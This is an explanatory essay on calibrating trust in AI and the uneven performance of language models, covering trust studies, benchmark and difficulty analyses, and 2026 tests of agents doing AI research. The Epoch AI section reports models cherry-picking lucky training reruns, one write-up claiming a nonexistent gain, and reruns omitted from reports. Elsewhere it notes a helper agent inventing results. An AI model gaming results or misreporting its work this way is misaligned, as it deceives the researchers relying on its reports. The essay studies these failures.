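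Overtrusting AI is more dangerous than undertrusting it when overtrust leads people to work less carefully. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which a worker divides limited effort among projects done with AI. A worker who overestimates the AI puts too little effort into each project. Over some range, a larger and more capable AI can lower total output, because the worker's effort falls faster than the AI improves. A worker who underestimates the AI spends too long on each project, so output rises more slowly as the AI improves, but it still rises. The paper has no experimental data.

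### Does experience correct it?

Participants in the experiment with Morgan made 60 choices, so they had plenty of chances to learn. The table shows their average estimate of the AI's success rate before and after those choices.

| AI and type of problem | Belief before | Belief after | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan, easy problems | 89% | 71% | 66% |
| Morgan, hard problems | 79% | 70% | 66% |
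| Black box, easy problems | 75% | 61% | 66% |
| Black box, hard problems | 63% | 65% | 66% |

Both groups began by expecting the AI to do about 10 points better on the easy problems than on the hard ones, but by the end, experience had corrected this false belief on average. Some people still gave Morgan every problem, perhaps because they saw little difference between Morgan and people on the easy ones. The Morgan group ended up thinking that people solved 72% of the easy problems and Morgan 71%. Some projection remained in the original, larger sample, where people who rated Morgan highly on easy problems still tended to rate it highly on hard ones. In the black-box group, the two ratings had become almost unrelated.

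These were good conditions for learning because the researchers had sorted the problems into two colors and participants saw immediately whether each answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without that immediate feedback. Participants answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

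When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. They could not judge the assistant from the conversation alone, probably because the questions were so hard. Students who answered them without help got only 47% right, choosing between two options. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. These participants only had to learn whether an assistant was good or bad. Learning which tasks it is good at takes many more checked answers, and outside an experiment people don't have colors to tell the tasks apart.

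People get even less feedback about how much time AI saves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. People expected AI to save them 56 seconds per task on average, but it saved less than 8. On the easier versions it made them 10 seconds slower. They predicted quite accurately how long they would take alone, but they expected a task with AI to take 43 seconds when it took 86. More than half of those 86 seconds went on writing the prompt. The AI could almost certainly do tasks like these, but people had overlooked the work of asking for help and reading the reply.

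Practice made this misjudgment worse. Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do two without it, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two more. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to think it was faster. Like the programmers in METR's trial, they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken the other way.

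Warnings are easier to provide than experience, but they seem to change how much people trust AI more than they help people decide when to trust it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings about the risks of using language models for health information. The warnings lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation, but overall people did not become more confident about when to rely on the answers. Participants who knew more about AI did become more confident, while those who knew less mainly lost trust, which could make them less likely to follow good advice as well as bad.

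Teaching people about AI may help them judge when to rely on it. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review, cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which lessons about AI made people more likely to rely on a machine-learning model when it performed well and to hold back when its output was uncertain or flawed. BCG's half-hour overview had no such benefit. The two studies used very different systems, so they don't show which kind of teaching works for language models.

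Developers could instead show users how reliable a system is on the task at hand. In Gans's economic model, this helps most when mistakes are serious or the system's knowledge is patchy, and less as the system becomes more reliable overall. Such information can be useful even when it is imperfect. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people judged from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was correct. Some confidence scores were misleading, but people learned to correct for them over repeated trials. They too found out immediately after every judgment whether they had been right.

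## How well human difficulty predicts model success

ChatGPT's results on the school maths questions did not correlate with how difficult people found them. In most larger comparisons, models do worse on what people find harder, though the correlation is often weak.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on five kinds of task in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA models, and BLOOM models, which a group of scientists had developed openly. For each kind of task, the researchers looked for a measure that matched what people consider hard.

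| Task | What the model has to do | Measure of human difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | How often a digit has to carry |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Existing human assessments |
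| Transformations | Rework a text, for instance by listing a patient's drugs in alphabetical order | Length of the text and amount of change |

The researchers then used a survey to convert each measure to a common scale from 0 to 100, where the score is the percentage of people respondents would expect to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50.

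Every model got fewer answers right as difficulty rose, and the correlations were high except for the BLOOM models on addition. These measures compare questions of the same kind, such as short and long anagrams. Wang and colleagues also found that difficulty for people matched difficulty for models within one type of puzzle, and differed mainly between types.

But models also got easy questions wrong. The only almost perfect results Zhou and colleagues found were GPT-4's on science questions up to medium difficulty. After allowing for guessing, no LLaMA model reached 60% on even the easiest questions of any kind. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

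The newer models' failures were also harder to notice. Early models often produced no usable answer, which made it clear to the user that something was wrong. In later models, wrong answers that looked sensible replaced many of these non-answers. With a few exceptions, the models did not decline to answer more often as the questions got harder.

In a second survey, people judged whether a model's answers were correct. They could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more answers to those questions, and they accepted many wrong answers. The model's errors and people's failures to spot them were both rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, probably because anyone can check an anagram by counting letters. Most respondents were not experts, so a chemist would presumably catch more wrong answers about chemistry.

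These models all date from 2020 to 2023, and none was a reasoning model or could use tools. A current model that runs code will not fail at adding two numbers. But the general pattern could well continue after those particular errors are gone, with models succeeding less often on harder questions and still getting some easy ones wrong.

### A clear trend with scattered tasks

Human difficulty can strongly predict a model's success on average even when the model fails badly on an easy task. This table uses a hypothetical model and 15 hypothetical tasks, five at each level of human difficulty.

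| Human difficulty | Success rate on each of the five tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99%, 98%, 97%, 96%, 40% | 86% |
| Medium | 98%, 95%, 90%, 60%, 12% | 71% |
| Hard | 95%, 85%, 50%, 20%, 5% | 51% |

The model's average reliability falls steadily as tasks get harder for people. In 22 of the 25 possible pairs of one easy and one hard task, the model is more reliable on the easy one. Human difficulty therefore works well here as a rule for choosing between two unknown tasks.

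Human difficulty is much less useful for deciding whether to trust the model with a particular task. If the model attempts each of the five easy tasks 100 times, it fails 70 times in all, and 60 of those failures come from one task. A user who gives it that task every day will see it fail about 60% of the time, and the 86% average success rate doesn't match any of the five tasks. The user needs to know the model's local reliability, its rate of correct answers on one narrow kind of task. The trend across difficulty levels is a poor predictor of local reliability because the spread in success rates within each level is wider than the gap between levels.

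### Tasks that take people longer

The time a task takes a person is another measure of human difficulty, and it applies to very different kinds of work. METR, which ran the trial of programmers, uses this measure to compare models. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model has a 50% success rate.

Success should fall as tasks get longer, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, it will finish 90% of tasks with 10 steps, 37% of those with 100 and under 1% of those with 500. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better. METR's Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that success fell steeply with task length, on tasks mainly from software engineering and research. They also found that time horizons were growing rapidly.

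Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for the same fall in ordinary office work and found a much gentler one. They took 6,648 job tasks from a US Department of Labor catalogue, wrote up to two concrete examples of each, and had 41 language models attempt them. People with experience of the job rated the results from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits, and 60% of the responses scored that high.

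The researchers fitted this curve, where T is the number of minutes a person would need:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance of success. The table compares the fitted curve with a hypothetical steep one whose log-odds fall by 2 for every tenfold increase in length.

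| Time a person needs | Fitted curve | Invented steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 12% |

On the steep curve, a slightly better model can suddenly do a whole band of tasks that earlier models failed, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. On the flat curve, a better model improves a little on everything, like a rising tide. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to over 70%, with similar gains on shorter and longer ones.

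Some of the flatness may come from the method. GPT-4 first screened the catalogue and removed tasks on which it estimated that AI would save less than 10% of the time, which probably removed many tasks that models fail, both short and long. The raters also estimated the durations, and errors in those estimates would weaken any measured relationship between duration and success. If people overlook errors as often as Zhou and colleagues found, they may also miss more of them in a long report than in a short email, which would inflate success rates on long tasks. Most of METR's tasks, by contrast, have a definite right outcome, so work that is plausible but wrong still counts as a failure.

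Even at face value, the flat curve gives limited support to human intuition. Users need not expect a sharp drop in success at some particular task length, but they can predict very little about whether a model will succeed from how long the task takes a person. In roughly half of the job families, length had no statistically significant effect. The type of work mattered more. Success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in the written side of installation, maintenance and repair, a gap about three times the difference made by a tenfold increase in length.

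The flat curve also means that time horizons can grow quickly with only small gains in success rate. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. On their curve, doubling a task's length lowers success by only about 2 percentage points, so a model needs to improve by only about that much for its time horizon to double. On the invented steep curve, it would need to improve by about 15 points near the middle.

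### Models that do well on one benchmark do well on others

Comparing models, rather than tasks, reveals a stronger regularity. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, found that a model's rank on one benchmark usually resembles its rank on another. Across 17 benchmarks the median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. (Epoch's methods paragraph gives these last two figures the other way round.)

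Benchmarks rank models similarly enough that Epoch AI combines 41 of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from how well models did on it, not from what people find hard. A model scores higher by doing well on the harder benchmarks.

This is good evidence that people can trust a broad ranking when looking for a better model, but it doesn't show that a model's success on one task carries over to another. Suppose three models score 80%, 70% and 60% on one test and 40%, 30% and 20% on a second. The rankings match perfectly, but anyone who expects the best model to do as well on the second test as on the first will be off by 40 percentage points.

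The correlations also depend on which models are compared. METR's time-horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Benchmarks may disagree more when the comparison includes only models from the past year or so, which are the ones people choose between.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines why benchmark scores move together. It uses a statistical method that looks for common factors, and finds that one factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Every benchmark counts positively towards that factor. A second, much weaker factor separates models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced maths. The models that score highest on this second factor are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title refers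 to "Claudiness".

One explanation for the large factor is that models have a single underlying ability, so whatever raises it helps with everything. The other is that developers work on maths, coding and other skills separately, but customers want all of them, so the scores rise together. Both would produce the same results, but only the first gives much reason to expect a top-ranked model to do well on a task that no developer has thought about. Epoch's essay slightly favours the second explanation, because Claude's strength in agent work did not bring exceptional maths with it. The essay acknowledges that this is thin evidence, and the second factor is only borderline significant.

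### Single puzzles and single sentences

Benchmark averages hide the scatter among individual questions. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) shows this scatter in 200 Dutch word puzzles, each attempted by three native speakers. Each puzzle gives three clues to different senses of the same word. For example, the clues might describe a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, a drink like eggnog and the Dutch word for lawyer.

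The table shows the percentage of puzzles that four of the models solved, grouped by how many of the three people had solved them.

| Model | Nobody (43 puzzles) | One person (47) | Two people (53) | All three (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4 | 50.0 | 68.6 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 46.5 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 95.3 |

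All four models did better on the puzzles that more people had solved. But with maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people had failed. A user who didn't ask the model about those puzzles because people had failed them would have missed about 31 correct answers.

The model's errors were still concentrated in the puzzles that people found hard. Based on the figures in the table, a little over half of its errors were on those 43 puzzles, which make up about a fifth of the test. It failed about one in 20 of the puzzles that everyone had solved. The grouping is crude because only three people tried each puzzle, and a puzzle that all three missed might have been easy for a fourth.

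van Noord and Voors inspected the puzzles that only the model could solve and found no single cause. Familiar words were easier for people and models alike, which would explain part of the agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from memory. The clues derive from Dutch Wikipedia, and a simple search program with access to the relevant Wikipedia entries found the right word 69% of the time. A model that has absorbed much of Wikipedia has an advantage that no native speaker can match.

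In language, too, psychologists already know some of what confuses people. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested people and 31 models on seven kinds of confusing sentence. Four kinds were garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation. One example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." When asked whether the man hunted the deer, most people say yes, though the sentence doesn't state this.

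Among the models whose sizes are public, larger ones generally ranked the seven kinds of sentence by difficulty more like people did. Of all the models, OpenAI's o4-mini matched the human ranking most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93. *LEVANTE-bench* found a similar trend with children's tasks. However, with only seven kinds of sentence, one or two changes in rank would shift the correlation a lot.

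The scores differed even though the rankings were similar. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 got 46.8% right on garden-path sentences, where people got 25.8%. On the three other kinds of sentence, GPT-5 got 93.7% and people got 32.4%. Someone who had seen GPT-5 make no errors on "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain" would hardly expect it to have trouble with the garden-path sentence about the deer. High effort closed most of the gap between GPT-5's scores, raising it to between 81% and 94% on the four garden-path types.

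Amouyal and colleagues made the task hard for people by showing each word for less than half a second and allowing five seconds for the answer. Readers who could look back at the sentence would do better, so the low human scores partly reflect time pressure. The researchers also compared each confusing sentence with a plainer version. People did better on the plainer version, as did most mid-strength models. The weakest models did badly on both versions, and the strongest did well on both. Models therefore need not keep becoming more like people as they improve, because a model that gets everything in a test right does equally well on the items people find hard and the ones they find easy.

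### Rating what a task demands

A garden-path sentence, a sum with many carries and a question about an obscure city are all hard for people, but for different reasons, and a model may cope with one reason and not another. Zhou and a larger team tried to separate these reasons in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. They rate each question on 18 scales instead of one:

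- Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, keeping track of what other people believe, and picking out relevant information.
- Five cover knowledge, for instance of the natural sciences or of everyday life.
- Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared before, online or in textbooks and tests.
- Volume grows with the time that a fully competent person would need.

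A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, so a question with four options gets 75%.

The last two scales, volume and atypicality, measure things that people don't usually distinguish when they talk about difficulty. Ten simple sums, marked correct only if all ten are right, are harder to pass than one sum but need no more mathematical skill, so they score higher only on volume. Atypicality could in principle capture the difference between a common cipher and a rare one, a difference that hardly affects people but mattered a great deal to GPT-4.

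Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. The written instructions describe every level and give three example questions for each. For knowledge, the first five levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(level − 1) could answer a question at a given level, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The team has not yet checked these proportions against real people. The scales are still based on human difficulty, but each one covers a different kind.

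GPT-4o does the rating because people would take far too long. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 examples and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The five researchers had helped develop the method, so outsiders might agree with GPT-4o somewhat less.

### Fitting a model's abilities

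The team's test set, called ADeLe, has 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. To measure a model's ability on one scale, such as natural science, the researchers take these steps:

1. They run the model on all the questions.
2. At each level of the natural science scale, they keep only the questions that no other scale rates higher. A chemistry question with a level 5 logic puzzle inside it would otherwise make the model look bad at chemistry.
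3. They calculate the share of correct answers at each level and fit an S-shaped curve that falls as the level rises.
4. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

With d for the level and a for the ability, the curve has the form

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where k sets how sharply success falls. The 2025 preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* works through the example of Llama-3.1-405B, a large Meta model. About 3,800 questions remain after the second step, the model gets 62% of them right, and its ability in natural science comes out at 4.3. If someone padded the test with hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, the 62% would drop below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would be the same. An ability of 4.3 does not mean that the model is safe up to level 4.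 It means that the model fails about half the time at 4.3 and less often below that.

Estimating a model's ability on every scale gives a profile that can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. One small reasoning model from DeepSeek has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It scores 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical question requires level 2 or less on each of these scales, and 13.3% on the hard part of an olympiad benchmark, where questions require around level 4 and sometimes 5. It scores slightly lower on GPQA (59.1%) than on the easier olympiad questions (61.8%), although GPQA requires less reasoning. But GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, and small models tend to be weak in that area.

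### Predicting success on new questions

The researchers trained a separate program for each of 15 models to estimate, from a question's 19 ratings, the chance that the model will answer it correctly. They measured each program's accuracy by AUC, which here is the chance that the program gives a higher estimate to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A method that uses only the model's average score gives every question the same estimate, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

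The AUC averaged 0.84 for new questions from tasks the program had trained on, 0.81 when the researchers left whole tasks out of the training, and 0.75 when they left out whole benchmarks. A version of Llama trained to predict success from the text of the question also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new ones and much further on new benchmarks, presumably because it had learned clues that worked only for the benchmarks it had trained on. Even on new benchmarks, the program's estimated chances of success differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average.

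So the ratings carry over to unfamiliar tasks better than the wording does, but at 0.75 the program still puts one pair in four in the wrong order. Part of its success may come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, which is simpler than predicting which questions a model will miss within one benchmark. For example, GPT-4o scores 98.9% on a test of date arithmetic and 27.2% on a chemistry benchmark, and almost any sensible forecaster could tell which of the two is harder for it.

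The predictions were least reliable for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. For these models, the predictions' AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 on new benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make such models fail. Models have improved much since then, so the scales will need higher levels and harder questions to stay useful. The scales also cover only text, which leaves out the rope-tracing and shape-matching tasks on which Codex performed so unevenly.

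Building a profile takes thousands of answers from the model, so it is practical for developers but not for ordinary users. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to pick smaller test sets that cost less to run. It leaves out atypicality and volume, the two scales that measure what people are most likely to miss when they judge skill.

The study compared its predictions only with those of other programs, not with people's. In Carlini's test, people predicted GPT-4's success only slightly better than chance, but the questions were different. It is therefore unknown how much less accurate an experienced user's predictions would be than those based on the 19 ratings, or whether seeing the ratings would improve the user's judgment.

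## Uneven performance in AI research in 2026

People might expect a system that proves famous theorems to manage an ordinary research project. In November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly solved 49 of 50 unpublished, well-defined calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day.

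When researchers gave AI agents AI research projects in 2026, the agents mostly failed, even though thousands of people publish such research every year. This work is more ordinary than proving the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had done in 167 years.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as SDPO, a method that people had recently published in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary training by reward, a model receives only a score for each attempt. If a long program crashes, the model learns that it failed but not which part was at fault. SDPO also uses the error message, so the model learns more from each failure.

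GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips used for AI training, and no internet access. Neither had seen the SDPO paper. They had to improve on a strong existing method, and the researchers compared their gain with SDPO's:

share of the gain = (model's method − existing method) ÷ (SDPO − existing method)

If SDPO had raised a test score from 50 to 70, for example, a method that reached 53 would have a share of 15%.

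Sol achieved 35% on a generous count, but its method made training much slower, and part of the gain didn't come from the method. Correcting for both lowers the estimate to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up claimed one.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so more runs give more chances of a high score. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average beat the method's true score by about 1.5 points, even if the method is useless. The transcripts show that both models recognized this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out.

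GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI finished its report, and both showed signs of having memorized the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the human result, and Fable 5 also fell short of it when the researchers gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble making a known idea work as well as coming up with new ones.

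This is a high bar, because a published method is one that worked, and many human attempts to invent one presumably fail too. The test also covers only one method. But there is other evidence that agents have trouble with new ideas. When the company Prime Intellect had agents try to improve a measurable result without internet access, stronger models chose and ran their experiments better, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

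Sol's result is more surprising because, according to The Decoder, Sol had also post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, on its own from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training covers the stages of training that follow next-word prediction. An outsider could easily assume that a system able to train a model could also improve the way models are trained.

### Two unpublished papers

Epoch AI's task came with a score to improve. Most research has no such score, so someone has to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and researchers who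 had written the original then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference.

One question was how far people can control the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that analyzes tables has changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for GPUs, and access to the open web.

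The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. The original authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas and found a few minor results interesting, but they scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents gave up on their best ideas too early. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that the approach could not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

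AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's coauthors predicted how the agents would do. (Some questions had only eleven answers.)

| What the agents might do | Prediction | Result |
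|---|---|---|
| Write a paper that earns at least a "weak accept" | Median chance of 30% | Neither did |
| Find something of interest to the original authors | Median chance of 60% | They did, in a small way |
| Take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected it | They did |
| Get stuck in errors they couldn't fix | 9 of 11 expected it | They fixed all but one |
| Cherry-pick results | 7 of 11 expected it | No sign of hidden or misrepresented results, though one reviewer suspected after-the-fact choices |

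The forecasters were specialists who knew exactly how the agents would work. They predicted the agents' poor judgment but badly underestimated their engineering, so a team that relied on these predictions would have done work itself that it could safely have given to the agents.

The agents also reported their results more honestly than the models in Epoch AI's test. They dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them, and the main agents caught all five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misrepresented a result. One possible reason is that Epoch AI's models were trying to raise a score, which gave them an incentive to look for lucky runs.

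Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to a different one. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is near. To check whether the software around the model had caused the failures, they repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. It found real data but otherwise failed in similar ways. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost 100 hours unused.

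They could not test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also have lowered its score on Epoch AI's test.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

Agents need not complete whole projects to be useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report with the subtitle "The jagged frontier", measures how the company's own researchers use them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

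| Work handed to agents | Period | Finished without help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
| The same | October | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| The same | October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code to run finished models and serve them to users | August to mid-October | 25% |

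The type of work again mattered more than its length. In October, the success rate was 11 percentage points lower for longer tasks than for shorter ones, but 54 points lower for writing serving code than for watching training runs. Few people would have guessed this, since coding is supposed to be what agents do best. The two kinds of work may also differ in length and difficulty, which would explain some of the gap.

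All these rates measure accuracy in use, meaning accuracy on the tasks researchers chose to give agents. OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed between March and October. The rise could come from better agents, researchers learning what agents can do, or both.

A successful task may also have needed human help. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, citing earlier OpenAI figures, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

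OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents valuable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the typical respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before, though running time doesn't measure output. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

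METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured how much a newer model sped up research work in a small pilot experiment. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because the experiment compared two models, it doesn't show how much faster people worked than they would have without AI. Running time is also an unusually clear target, and a researcher who has to decide what to study next may gain much less from the newer model.

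### Practice that resembles the real task

Most of the successes have results that a computer can check, and most of the failures involve decisions that it can't. The leading explanation is that training by reward works best on checkable tasks. A program can score an answer to a maths problem in a fraction of a second, so a model can make millions of scored attempts. One attempt at a research project takes days, and no program can reliably assess whether the question was worth asking. This adds to the unevenness from next-word training, which favors common tasks over rare ones.

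The practice must also resemble the real work. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) compares language models with robots trained in simulation. The company Figure taught a simulated robot to walk, collecting what it called years of practice in a few hours. The real robot then walked without adjustment. Hammering a nail is much harder to teach this way because a hammer shifts in the robot's hand, while a floor stays put. If the simulation gets the forces slightly wrong, the robot may learn a grip that fails with a real hammer. Robotics engineers call this mismatch between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap.

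Lee argues that Go, programming and mathematics are like walking, because training can closely match real use. A Python program follows the same rules in both. In mathematics, developers use Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and mathematicians are likely to accept a proof that passes. Most office work is more like hammering, because it involves clients and colleagues, whom nobody can simulate accurately. Lee therefore doubts that AI will cause the massive disruption many people expect in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

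The explanation fits the rejected papers well, since fixing a crashed machine has a clear test of success, unlike choosing convincing data. It fits some of the other evidence less well. Epoch AI's models failed at a task with a numerical score, and OpenAI's agents did badly on serving code, which a computer can at least run and time. A defender could reply that each test of a new training method takes hours of computing, too long for millions of rounds of practice, and that a training environment may not reproduce the complicated systems that serving code runs on.

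Both replies are reasonable, but a theory that can explain every failure this way predicts little. A model's performance on a checkable task also depends on whether developers have trained it on that task. Chess has exact rules, and DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered it by playing against itself, yet general-purpose language models still made illegal moves on unfamiliar boards. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting where AI could improve quickly than where a given model is good now.

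This explanation would be less plausible if models stayed weak at something developers had trained them on heavily, with easy checks and realistic practice, or if their research judgment improved rapidly without any such training. Progress that followed the invention of a good automatic judge of research would support it. Such a judge would have to recognize good papers, and nobody knows whether the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study could, because both papers in the study were poor. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, leaves open how quickly more targeted training could overcome the lack of creativity and judgment, and says that the team will keep running shadow evaluations to find out.

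### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the term "jagged frontier" in 2023, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors or made-up facts, which makes it harder to describe.

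In one test, Mollick had Fable recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website covering 35 major works, with notes drawn from Auden's published scholarship, and Mollick found no major errors in it. But the first version was a dull series of web pages and tests, and when he asked for something beautiful, he got a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm mattered that didn't take into account what Auden had said about it. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He isn't sure whether the model has poor taste, its taste differs from his, or his instructions were at fault.

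These trials come from one enthusiastic user. Epoch AI has tested models more systematically on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability, met the standard for employees.

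Simple errors also still occur. On October 6, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI.

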